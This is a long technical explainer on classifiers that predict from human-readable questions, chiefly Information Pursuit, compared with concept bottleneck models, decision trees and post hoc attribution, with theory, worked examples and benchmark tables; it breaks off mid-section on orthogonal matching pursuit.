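# Predictors built from human-readable questions, and whether interpretability by design delivers transparent models

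## What it means to build a predictor from readable questions

Some machine-learning classifiers (programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of labels) compute the label only from the answers to plain questions about the input. For a photograph of a bird, one question might be "Is the belly yellow?" The list of questions and answers can therefore also serve as an explanation of the prediction. Researchers call such a classifier interpretable by design because it computes its prediction from quantities that people can read. Most high-performing neural networks are black boxes, meaning that people cannot directly read their internal computation.

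In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) ran a classifier of this kind on a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher. The classifier began with its probability spread across 200 bird species. The first five answers were that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow throat and no yellow upperparts. These left nearly all the probability on four species: the flycatcher, the Tropical Kingbird, the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole. The sixth answer ruled out the jay and the oriole, which have black breasts. The seventh distinguished the flycatcher, which has a buff back, from the kingbird, which has a greyish one. After nine answers, the flycatcher had a probability of 99%.

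The probabilities can also favour a wrong answer at first. Given a handwritten 6, the same method examined a small patch near the centre of the image that contained part of a vertical stroke, and put most of the probability on 1. A patch about three pixels lower contained a horizontal stroke, and the probability moved to 2, 3, 6 and 8. Two patches later, 6 had more than 90% of the probability.

A query is a question whose meaning is clear to the user, defined formally as a function q that takes an input x and returns an answer q(x). The query set is the fixed list of queries the predictor may ask. In the bird case, it consists of 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour and shape of the beak, wings and head. The query-answer chain is the sequence of queries asked about one photograph, together with their answers. The posterior is the set of label probabilities given the answers so far.

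Answers can be hard (a discrete value, such as yes or no) or soft (a continuous score, such as 0.83 for "yellow belly"). A soft answer can hold much more information than a hard one.

### Choosing the next question

The program needs a measure of uncertainty to pick a good question. The standard one is entropy, a quantity from information theory, measured in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible labels y. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. An outcome with four equally likely options has 2 bits, as much as two fair coin flips.

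Mutual information is the number of bits that an answer is expected to remove:

I(q(X); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | q(X))

The last term is the average entropy that remains after the answer is known. In the flycatcher example, four species remain after the fifth question. If we assume for simplicity that they are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. "Is the breast black?" splits the four species into two pairs, so either answer leaves 1 bit and the question is worth 1 bit. A question that singles out one species is worth 0.81 bits, because three times in four it leaves three candidates. "Is the belly yellow?" is now worth nothing. Questions are worth less when their answers are unreliable. If the answer about the breast is wrong one time in ten, that question's value falls to 0.53 bits, and an error-free question about a single species, at 0.81 bits, becomes the better choice.

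Information Pursuit (IP), the best-developed method in this family, applies the idea greedily, looking only one step ahead, because finding the strategy with the shortest chains on average is intractable. At every step it computes the mutual information between each query's answer and the label, given the answers so far, and asks the query with the highest value. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) equivalently describes this as choosing the query that leaves the least conditional entropy. The first query is the same for every input because there are no answers yet. Questioning stops when one label passes a set probability, or when every remaining query offers negligible information.

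If the answers had been perfectly reliable, the sixth and seventh questions would have identified the flycatcher. The run needed two more questions to reach 99%, probably because a fallible neural network supplies the answers and the probability model allows for its errors. Across all the bird photographs, chains averaged 14.7 questions.

The method is older than deep learning. *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images* (Geman and Jedynak, 1996) called it active testing and compared it to the parlour game Twenty Questions. The hypotheses were possible positions of a road, and the tests were filters that respond to short road segments. The program chose each test to remove as much uncertainty as possible given the earlier results. It followed highways in southern France for about 100 kilometres without human help after being given a starting point and a direction. Later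 researchers used the same rule to identify birds by questioning a human user. They assumed that the answers are independent of one another once the species is known, to keep the computation manageable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2022 by modelling the answers with a deep network.

### The four parts

Any predictor of this kind needs a set of queries, a component that answers them, a rule that picks the next query, and a classifier that turns the answers into a label. Each part can fail on its own, so it helps to consider them separately.

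The query set determines which terms the system can use in its explanations. In the tutorial *Foundations of Interpretable AI* (2025), Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal explain that the set can come from experts in the field, such as birders or doctors, or from a large language model prompted to list the attributes of each category. Expert lists tend to reflect practice better, but labelling thousands of images with hundreds of attributes is expensive.

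The method of answering questions varies by task. To sort newspaper headlines by topic, Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked whether a given word occurs, which a simple lookup answers without error. For handwritten digits, each query asks about a patch of the image, and the answer is the pixels in that patch. In both cases, the answer measures almost exactly what the question means. For birds, a convolutional neural network (a standard type of image-recognition network) looks at the whole photograph and returns yes or no for each attribute. Nobody can read how it reaches those answers. The bird classifier, though interpretable by design, therefore contains a black box, and its readable part begins at that network's output.

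The examples so far use IP to select questions, but a system can also skip selection and use every answer. The classifier then computes the posterior and outputs the most probable label. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) treats the chain of questions and answers as both the basis for the prediction and the model's explanation. The chain does show what goes into the classifier, but not how the classifier weighs the answers. In *Interpretable by Design*, the posterior comes from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a probability model of its data, so a user can see the probabilities change after each answer but cannot read the formula that changes them.

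### Concept bottleneck models and decision trees

The closest relative of the query chain is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), developed for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A CBM computes its prediction as f(g(x)). The function g maps the image x to k scores, one for each named concept, and f predicts the label from those scores alone. To build a CBM, the developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to k units, and adds a training penalty for each unit's error in predicting its concept. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes to classify the 200 bird species and 10 clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays.

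The two stages were trained in three ways. The independent version trains f to predict the label from the true concept values, and the sequential version trains it on the scores that an already trained g produces. The joint version trains both stages together, with λ weighting the penalty for concept errors, so errors on the label can change the concept scores.

The bottleneck allows intervention, in which a user replaces a concept value with a corrected one and observes the new prediction. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can delete it and see whether the arthritis grade changes. Soft answers complicate intervention. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes raw scores as input, a practice that *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls soft concept encoding, so a user could not enter a plain "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues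 instead used the 95th percentile of the concept's score over the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

A CBM scores all its concepts at once, whereas a query chain includes only questions that the earlier answers haven't settled. A CBM also usually combines its scores into a weighted sum for each label, although the x-ray model used a small three-layer network instead. With 112 concepts and 200 species, the weighted sums use 22,400 weights in total. To understand one prediction, a reader has to consider 112 scores and their weights, compared with roughly 15 answers in a typical bird chain.

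In their tutorial, Chattopadhyay and colleagues make three further criticisms of weighted sums: they cannot express a rule in which one attribute matters only when another is present, lay users may not want explanations in the form of coefficients, and the explanation is the same for every input in a class. The last criticism seems overstated, because the concept scores differ between photographs of the same species even though the weights are the same, so each concept's contribution still varies.

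Decision trees are the classical way to predict with yes-or-no questions, and a query chain looks just like one branch of a tree. The two differ in where their estimates come from. The usual procedure for growing a tree picks the question at each node by measuring information gain on the training examples that reached that node. Every question divides those examples again, a problem called data fragmentation. The bird collection holds 11,788 photographs. If each question halves them, about a dozen are left after ten questions and fewer than one after fourteen, roughly the length of an average chain. A question chosen using a dozen photographs will often reflect accidents of the sample.

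IP avoids this by fitting one probability model to all the training data and using it to compute information gains. It builds only the branch of the tree that the current input follows. Chains for newspaper headlines averaged 199 queries, a depth that Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider impossible for a standard tree. But if the probability model misrepresents how answers and labels are related, IP will choose poor questions and report misplaced confidence.

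A tree is also no more readable than its questions. Neural decision trees learn the question at each node from data, and the bird photographs that go left or right at a node give little idea of what the question is.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

The alternative is to train a model without regard to readability and then explain its behaviour afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it doesn't change the model or its accuracy. For images, the common methods give each pixel a score.

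A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the pixels to which the model's output for a label is locally most sensitive. It shows the gradient of that output with respect to each pixel, meaning the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often an all-black image, to the real image. It multiplies that average by the pixel's total change to get the pixel's score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real image and on the baseline.

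Shapley-value methods score each feature by the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to a subset of the others. The formula comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a payoff among players. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, practical versions sample or approximate, and they also need a rule for replacing the missing features.

These methods return one fixed set of scores for a finished prediction, whereas a query chain shows the order of the evidence and the posterior after each piece. Critics also doubt that the scores reflect what the model computed.

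### What the evidence has to settle

Whether interpretability by design is the better route depends first on how much information a predictor loses by being restricted to a set of readable queries. Queries about which words occur in a headline discard word order, and no later stage can recover it. Stopping after 15 answers out of 312 may lose a little more. The loss could be negligible when the experts' vocabulary covers the task, as it might for a disease that doctors define by a list of signs, but severe when it does not.

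The other question is whether the readable part accurately describes the model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe their explanations as guaranteed to be faithful, faithfulness being the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. The guarantee covers the step from answers to label but not the step from image to answers, and the bird data give a concrete reason to worry about that earlier step. Because the original annotations were noisy, both research groups assigned attributes by majority vote within a species, so if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. A network can then score well on "Is the belly yellow?" by recognising the species, even in a photograph where the belly is out of sight, and the chain of questions and answers would look the same as if the network had detected the belly's colour.

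CBMs face the same difficulty, along with leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and interventions less effective. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in trained CBMs did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. This finding needs some caution because it relies on post hoc methods, whose faithfulness is disputed.

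## What the theory guarantees, and what it assumes

A chain of questions should be short enough to read, yet it should leave out nothing that bears on the label. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined these two aims in one optimisation problem. Write X for the input and Y for its label. A strategy π is a rule that takes the questions and answers so far and returns either another query or a signal to stop. The best strategy is the one that solves

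minimise E[length of chain_π(X)]

subject to E[D(p(Y | X), p(Y | chain_π(X)))] ≤ ε

Here E is the average over inputs, D measures how far apart two sets of label probabilities are, and ε is a tolerance the developer sets. The constraint means that the chain alone should, on average, give almost the same label probabilities as the full input.

One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)), the average number of bits lost by using probabilities q when the true ones are p. The constraint then reduces to

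H(Y | chain_π(X)) − H(Y | X) ≤ ε

so the chain may leave at most ε bits more uncertainty than the full input does. The information gained from each answer adds up along the chain. A good strategy therefore collects nearly all the information that the input holds about the label, I(X; Y), in as few questions as possible.

### The sufficiency assumption

The tolerance can be small only if the query set Q is sufficient, meaning that its answers determine the label's probabilities as well as the full input does. Formally, for every input x and label y,

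p(y | x) = p(y | {x′ : q(x′) = q(x) for every q in Q})

Two inputs with identical answers to every query must therefore have identical label probabilities. Queries about which words occur fail this test if, say, the headlines "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" belong under different topics. No strategy can then bring the gap below I(X; Y) − I(Q(X); Y), where Q(X) is the full set of answers.

*Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also assumes sufficiency. IP does not test this assumption, because it compares queries only with one another, never with the full input. The 2022 paper leaves to future work the search for query sets that are readable, sufficient and quick to use. Benchmark experiments, which come later, show how much an insufficient set reduces accuracy.

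### Why the best strategy is out of reach

Each query depends only on the answers so far, so the possible chains form the branches of a tree, and no complete chain is the beginning of another. Coding theorists call such a set of chains prefix-free. Without this property, explanations would be ambiguous. If "Yellow belly? Yes" were the whole explanation for one photograph of a kingbird and also the beginning of a longer chain ending in "flycatcher", a reader who saw that answer would not know whether to conclude "kingbird" or wait for more.

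*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) refers to finding the tree with the shortest average branch as the Optimal Decision Tree problem. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that always found the best tree would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof starts from a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets, in which the solver must pick triples from a list so that every element appears in exactly one of them. The teaching page *Decision Tree* explains how the puzzle becomes a questioning game, with the question "Is the object one of these three?" for each triple and "Is it this object?" for each element. In the optimal tree, questions about triples that don't overlap come first, followed by questions that separate the members of whichever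 triple contains the object. Such a tree exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find the optimal tree could also solve the puzzle.

Adler and Heeringa (2005) proved in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the lowest average number of questions unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

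### The greedy rule and when it stops

Formally, IP works as follows. For a particular input x, let S_k be the set of inputs that would give the same answers as x to the first k queries. Then

q₁ = argmax I(q(X); Y)

q_{k+1} = argmax I(q(X); Y | S_k)

where argmax picks the query in Q with the highest value and breaks ties arbitrarily.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two stopping rules. The information rule ends the chain after L queries if the best remaining query is worth at most ε bits and this stays true at each of the next T steps. The confidence rule ends it if the most probable label has probability at least 1 − ε and this also holds for the next T steps. The developer chooses T, a patience parameter, by checking performance on held-out data. The bird runs used the information rule with ε = 0.007.

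The confidence rule suits tasks in which the input determines the label. If even a specialist with the full x-ray could be only 80% sure of a diagnosis, a correct model should seldom reach 99%, and questioning could continue until the queries ran out. The information rule avoids that problem, but the argument for it holds in only one direction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that once a chain is as informative about the label as the full input, every remaining query provides zero bits of information. But every remaining query can also provide zero bits when the chain is still much less informative than the full input. This can happen, for example, when the query set is insufficient.

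An example small enough to work by hand shows the rule at its best. Four birds are equally likely, and there are three queries:

| Bird | Crest? | Yellow belly? | Hooked beak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no |

As in the flycatcher example, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. The crest and belly questions would each provide 1 bit, and the beak question 0.81 bits. IP breaks the tie by selecting, say, the crest question. If the answer is yes, A and B remain, and either of the other questions would separate them. If the answer is no, C and D remain. Neither has a hooked beak, so the beak question now provides no information, while the belly question provides 1 bit. Either way, the belly question identifies the bird, and both stopping rules then end the chain.

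Every chain has two questions. No strategy can average fewer, because a yes-or-no answer removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty on average. Asking about the beak first would identify A after one question, B after two, and C and D after three, an average of 2.25.

### Questions that are useful only together

Greedy choice works in that example because each question is useful by itself. Suppose instead that the label is "yes" when exactly one of two facts, a and b, is true, and "no" otherwise. This relation is called exclusive or, written a XOR b. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the other. Learning only a leaves even odds on the label, so a alone gives zero bits of information about it. The same holds for b alone, but learning both determines the label.

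Suppose there is also a third query, c, whose answer agrees with the label 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to a and b. IP asks c first because it provides 1 − h(0.6) = 0.029 bits of information about the label, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, while a and b individually provide none. They still provide none individually after c is answered, so the information rule with no patience stops there at 60% accuracy, although asking both would have given certainty. With ε above 0.029, the rule would have stopped before the first query, with 50% accuracy.

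Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced the patience parameter for cases like this. With T = 1, IP takes one more step after c even though no remaining query seems worth asking on its own. It picks a or b arbitrarily, say a. Query b now provides 0.971 bits, so IP asks it, and the answer determines the label. The confidence rule with a threshold of 99% would also have continued past c. Either rule restores the accuracy, but the chain c, a, b is one question longer than necessary.

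It also becomes less effective as more facts interact. If the label depends on whether an odd number of k facts are true, no fact is informative until the other k − 1 are known, so T must be at least k − 1. IP must also pick the right facts by chance from all the queries that are uninformative at that point. If the set contains a, b and 100 irrelevant queries, a random tie-break picks a or b about 2% of the time.

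With patience, whether a chain ends after question L depends on the answers to the T questions that follow. Two inputs could therefore share their first L answers, with one chain ending there and the other continuing. To keep the chains prefix-free, the developer has to leave those T questions in the explanation.

Greedy choice works well for quantities with diminishing returns, called submodular, where an item adds less to a large collection than to a small one. Golovin and Krause (2011) extended the idea to choices that depend on earlier outcomes. The XOR case violates the condition because b gives no information at the start but nearly a full bit once a is known.

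### How many questions the greedy rule needs

The 2022 paper proves one bound on the average length of IP's chains, under two favorable conditions. The input must determine the label, and the query set must contain every yes-or-no question about the label, including ones like "Is it one of these 100 species?" IP then needs between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1 questions on average. For 200 equally common species, H(Y) = log₂ 200, so the range is 7.64 to 8.64 questions. The lower limit applies to any strategy, for the same reason as in the four-bird example. The upper limit holds because IP always picks the question closest to an even split, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining probability.

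Readable query sets are very different. A birder can see whether a bird has a yellow belly, but not whether it belongs to an arbitrary list of 100 species. With readable attributes, IP needed 14.7 questions on the bird photographs, and the readability requirement might plausibly explain the extra six or seven.

Later work by the same group points to a different cause. In *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (2024), Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues ran the greedy rule on the same 312 attributes but took the answers from the annotations instead of a neural network. The rule identified the species in 7.70 questions on average, 0.06 above the theoretical minimum. When the answers contain no errors, the readable questions are almost as efficient as any questions could be.

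They also proved a bound that explains this efficiency. Suppose that, at every step, IP can find a question whose probability of a "yes" is within δ of one-half. If the label determines every answer, and the answers together determine the label, then the average number of questions is at most

H(Y) / h(½ + δ)

Until IP identifies the label, each answer yields at least h(½ + δ) bits, and the label has only H(Y) bits of entropy. Even splits correspond to δ = 0. At δ = 0.4, where questions split the probability 90 to 10, the bound is only about twice the entropy. The bird attributes have δ = 0.22, and a second collection, of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, has δ = 0.17.

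| Average number of questions | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any strategy, H(Y) | 7.64 | 5.64 |
| Greedy rule, measured | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Upper bound of Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 8.93 | 6.17 |
| Upper bound of Loveland (1985) | 17.44 | 12.69 |
| Upper bound of Dasgupta (2004) | 161.86 | 88.31 |

Dasgupta's figure is so high partly because his bound assumes nothing about how evenly the questions split the labels. Without such an assumption, greedy selection can do badly. Loveland constructed problems with n labels in which it needs at least n/16 times as many questions as the best strategy, or 12.5 times as many for 200 labels. His examples must involve very unequal probabilities, because Adler and Heeringa proved that when all labels are equally likely, greedy selection needs at most ln(n) + 1 times the best average number of questions, or 6.3 times for 200 labels.

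The paper acknowledges a practical weakness in the new bound, which is that nobody knows δ in advance. It measured δ by running the greedy rule on the whole collection and recording the splits.

These bounds also require the label to determine every answer. The bird data meet this condition because the answers were set by majority vote within each species. The XOR trap cannot arise then, since a query provides zero bits only when its answer is already known. The condition fails when labels are coarse. For example, a diagnosis of "ill" or "healthy" does not determine the answers, because patients with the same disease have different symptoms. In such cases the bounds do not apply, and some questions may be useful only in combination.

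### Wrong answers

The best explanation for most of the gap between 7.70 and 14.7 is that a network answering from photographs makes mistakes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues extended their 2024 bound to answers that are wrong with a fixed probability α, independently of the label and of one another. The ceiling becomes

H(Y) / (h(½ + δ) − h(α))

where δ now describes the splits in the observed answers, errors included. If the true bird attributes still split the remaining probability as evenly as before, an error rate of 5% raises the ceiling from 8.93 questions to 12.8, and a rate of 10% raises it to 17.4. The observed 14.7 lies between the two. This is only a rough comparison, because the bird system also used an approximate probability model and a different stopping rule. The ceilings also apply only up to a confidence of about 98% and 96% respectively. Past that point one species dominates,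 and no question splits the probability evenly enough to satisfy the assumption.

Earlier analyses of noise often let the questioner repeat a question and take the majority answer. That works with an unreliable laboratory test but not with a trained network, which normally makes the same mistake each time it is given the same photograph. Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) studied this persistent noise in *Sequential Information Maximization*. They proved that in some cases greedy selection gathers nearly as much information as possible, if the noise meets a condition they call separability. They also constructed examples in which separability is too small and the greedy rule fails to pick informative questions. Their guarantee concerns how much information a given number of questions gathers, whereas the 2024 bound concerns how many questions a confident prediction needs.

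Neither result fits a real answering network exactly. Assuming independent errors is unrealistic when a network mistakes one species for another, because it will probably get several attributes wrong at once, all in favour of the wrong species. Each mistaken answer could then raise the probability that IP assigns to that species.

### The probabilities are estimates

All these results also assume that IP has the true probabilities linking answers to labels. In practice, it has to learn them. The 2023 version trains one network to choose queries and another to predict labels from whatever answers are available. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to this training problem picks exactly the queries that IP would pick. Their proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that training covers every partial chain IP might encounter. Real networks have a limited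 number of weights, and training may not find the best values for them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that trained networks pick the same queries as IP.

Errors in how a system represents its queries can also reduce accuracy. One variant of IP represents each query as a vector of numbers, often taken from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. Its formula for selecting queries assumes that these vectors are exactly right. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi, 2025) proves that, in a simplified linear model with k relevant queries, each with a weight of at least w, vectors off by no more than a small distance r can raise the squared prediction error by at least 0.405(k − 1)r²w². Doubling r quadruples this minimum increase. The theorem concerns errors in the worst direction, so a typical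 error of the same size may do less damage.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued that the query-answer pairs explain a prediction completely because the prediction is "solely a function" of them. This property guarantees that two photographs with the same chain of pairs get the same label. A saliency map comes with no comparable guarantee. But the guarantee holds even if the probabilities were learned badly or the answers are false, as long as the classifier sees only the chain.

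In the first of three computations between the photograph and the label, a network answers the questions. The guarantee does not cover this step, so the chain of questions and answers can misdescribe the bird even though it accurately records what the classifier received.

Next, the system chooses a question. In the 2022 version, a user could list the estimated information gain of every query and confirm that IP selected the highest. In the 2023 version, a network maps the answers so far directly to a score for each query. The user can see which query scored highest, but the score is not an amount of information and there is no calculation to check.

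The last computation turns the answers into a label. In their 2022 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that the mapping a concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns from concepts to labels is "still a black-box", and they reject the usual remedy, a weighted sum, as often unrealistic. But nobody can read their own mapping from answers to labels either, whether it is the variational autoencoder of 2022 or the deep network of 2023. Taken literally, the objection applies to their classifier as much as to a CBM with a nonlinear final stage, and more than to a CBM with a weighted sum, whose coefficients can be inspected.

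Their best reply is that a user can watch the posterior change after each answer. In the 2022 version the change follows Bayes' rule:

p(y | S_k) ∝ p(q_k(x) | y, S_{k−1}) × p(y | S_{k−1})

The new probability of a species is proportional to its old probability times the chance of getting this answer for a bird of that species, given the earlier answers. That chance has a plain meaning, even though a network computes it. If the model put the chance of a yellow belly at 5% for a Great Crested Flycatcher, a birder would know it was wrong. A nonlinear CBM has no such intermediate number. The 2023 version also reports a posterior after every answer, but its network outputs that posterior directly, without a separate term for each answer that a birder could check.

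The posterior shows when the classifier changed its estimate, but not always which answers mattered. In the XOR example, the probability of the correct label could go from 50% to 60% after c, stay at 60% after a, and jump to 100% after b. A user would probably credit b with the jump and dismiss a. If IP had broken the tie the other way and asked b first, the user would have dismissed b instead. To discover that both matter, the user would have to change each answer in turn and rerun the classifier. That takes 15 reruns for a chain of 15 yes-or-no answers, but a complete account of how the answers interact would cover 32,768 combinations.

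## Four ways to compute the next question

To apply the IP rule, a program needs the probability of each answer for each label, given the answers so far. The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to count training examples. If the answers so far are that a bird has a perching shape and a yellow belly, the program could collect the training photographs with those two answers and count how often each remaining attribute appears in each species.

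Counting works for a few questions, then fails because the matching photographs run out, as also happens in decision trees. Suppose only eight photographs match, four from each of two species. A question whose answer is a coin flip has 1 chance in 128 of separating the species perfectly. Among 300 such questions, about two will do so, and each will score 1 bit, the maximum. The program would then choose a worthless question over one that is right nine times in ten.

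Under the older assumption that answers are independent once the label is known, the program needs only one number for each pair of attribute and species, and every photograph of a species helps to estimate it. But the program counts repeated evidence twice. Suppose two species are equally likely, and the answer to "Is the belly yellow?" is "yes" for 80% of photographs of the first and 20% of photographs of the second. A second question, about the colour of the underside, always gets the same answer. After the first "yes", the program calculates that the second question will provide 0.18 bits of information about the species on average, although its answer is already known. After the second "yes", the program raises the probability of the first species to 94%, when the true probability is still 80%.

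### Modelling all the answers

In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker one. Their method, generative IP, treats the answers as independent given both the label y and a latent vector z, a list of numbers that stands for unnamed causes such as lighting or camera position:

p(answers, z, y) = p(y) p(z) ∏ p(q(x) | z, y)

The product runs over all queries. In the example above, z could represent how yellow the underside looks in a particular photograph. A "yes" to the first question makes a yellow underside more probable, so the model assigns a high probability to a "yes" to the second question and gives that question little value.

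A variational autoencoder learns these probabilities with two networks. The encoder takes the label and all the answers for a training example and outputs a range of plausible values for z. The decoder takes a value of z and a label and outputs a probability for each answer. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder gives the actual answers a high probability, while the values of z stay close to a simple standard distribution. IP uses only the decoder.

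To pick the first query, the program draws many values of z from the standard distribution, runs the decoder on them for each label, and averages the results. This gives the joint probability of each answer and each label, which the program uses to calculate mutual information.

Later queries are harder, because the values of z must now fit the answers already received. Drawing values at random and keeping those that fit would bring back the problem of counting, since fewer and fewer would fit as the chain grew. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead used the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which changes z repeatedly in small steps:

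z_new = z + η ∇U(z) + √(2η) ζ

Here η sets the step size, ζ is random noise, and U(z) is the logarithm of the joint probability, for a given label, of z and the answers so far. The gradient ∇U moves z towards values that explain the answers better, and the noise stops it from settling on a single value. The values that z passes through form an approximate sample of those that fit the answers. The program starts each run where the run for the previous question ended. It averages the decoder's outputs over the run, updates the label probabilities by Bayes' rule, and computes the information gain of every query.

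The digit experiments needed a change to this model because their queries are overlapping 3 × 3 patches, and patches that share pixels cannot be independent, even given z. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder on individual pixels and multiplied the pixel probabilities to get the probability of a patch.

Generative IP has to repeat this work for every question about every image. A black-and-white 3 × 3 patch has 512 possible contents, so with ten digits and 676 patch positions, each step involves about 3.5 million combinations of patch, content and digit. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method took about 47 seconds per question. At that rate, asking five questions about each of the 10,000 test images would take 27 days.

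### Training a network to choose

The program does not need the probability of every answer, only the identity of the best query. Variational IP, the 2023 version by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, therefore has one network, the querier, pick that query directly, while the other, the classifier, predicts the label from the earlier answers plus the new one. Training adjusts both to minimise

E[D(P(Y | X), P̂(Y | q(X), S))], where q is the querier's choice given S

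S is a randomly generated history of queries and answers, P̂ is the classifier's output, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The quantity measures how far the classifier's output is, after one more answer, from the probabilities that the full input would justify. Those probabilities are unknown, so training instead penalises the classifier for giving the correct label a low probability, which leads to the same solution.

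To see why the best querier follows the IP rule, fix a particular history s. For any query, the best classifier outputs the true posterior, and the average divergence is then

I(X; Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s)

The first term is the information the full input still holds about the label, which is the same for every query. The second is the information the query would provide. The loss is therefore lowest for the most informative query.

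The querier should be trained on histories like those that will occur in use, but these depend on which queries it will choose once trained. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. In the first, they generated histories at random by uniformly picking an example, a number k, and then k queries. Random histories alone would waste much of the training, because the 312 bird attributes have about 10⁹⁴ possible subsets and IP would never encounter most of them. In the second stage, they generated histories with the current querier, so the histories changed as it improved.

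Both networks take an input with one slot for every query, and a mask hides the slots of queries not yet asked. Ordinary gradient training cannot improve the querier, because a small change in its scores usually leaves the top-scoring query unchanged. The training procedure therefore computes gradients as if the querier had made a smooth, weighted choice.

The scores are not in bits, so the program cannot directly apply the information rule for stopping. For tasks where the input leaves real doubt about the label, it instead stops once new answers barely change the entropy of the posterior.

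Variational IP took 0.11 seconds per question on MNIST, roughly 1/400 of the time the generative version took on the same server. To see how much performance was lost for this speed, Chattopadhyay and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of questions and measured the area under the curve, scaled by the size of the query set. A larger area means higher accuracy with fewer questions.

Two of the baselines are reinforcement-learning methods, which train a network by trial and error to pick a fixed number of queries. The reward depends on the predicted probability of the correct label. RAM receives it only after the last query, while RAM+ receives it after every query. Another baseline picks queries at random and uses variational IP's classifier.

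| Task | Random | RAM | RAM+ | Generative IP | Variational IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| News headlines | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| MNIST digits | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |

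The generative version did slightly better on three tasks and the variational version on two. Even a small difference in area can mean a large difference in accuracy on short chains, which readers care about most, because the area covers chains of every length. The gap of 0.020 on birds is averaged over 312 questions. If it all came from the first 30, accuracy over those 30 would differ by about 20 percentage points on average.

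The random baseline uses the same classifier as variational IP, so the gap between them shows how much the choice of questions matters. The gap is largest for headlines, where most of the 1,000 listed words are absent from any given headline, and smallest for MNIST, probably because even random patches soon cover much of a digit.

Reinforcement learning could in principle beat the greedy rule, because it can learn to ask a question that is useful only in combination with a later one. In these experiments it did worse than both versions of IP on every task, and on headlines RAM did worse than random selection. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that rewards arriving only after a long series of queries give too little guidance, whereas variational IP gets feedback on each query. This can explain only part of the gap, because RAM+ also gets feedback at every step and still does worse. They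 partly attribute the headlines result to training the reinforcement-learning classifier alongside a querier that has 1,000 options, since a poor querier gives the classifier poor histories to learn from.

### Describing an image as a sum of concepts

Variational IP still requires training a querier, which takes about four days on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) describes a setting in which the IP rule becomes a simple geometric calculation and needs no training.

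They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that converts both pictures and phrases into vectors. A picture's vector tends to point in a similar direction to the vector of a phrase that describes it. They aimed to approximate the image vector x as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, such as those for "striped fur" and "long tail".

Orthogonal matching pursuit, an established method in signal processing, builds such a sum greedily. It picks the concept vector best aligned with x, finds the weight that brings it closest to x, and subtracts the weighted vector from x. It then picks the concept best aligned with the remainder, recalculates all the weights together, and repeats these steps until the remainder is small or the sum has a set number of concepts.

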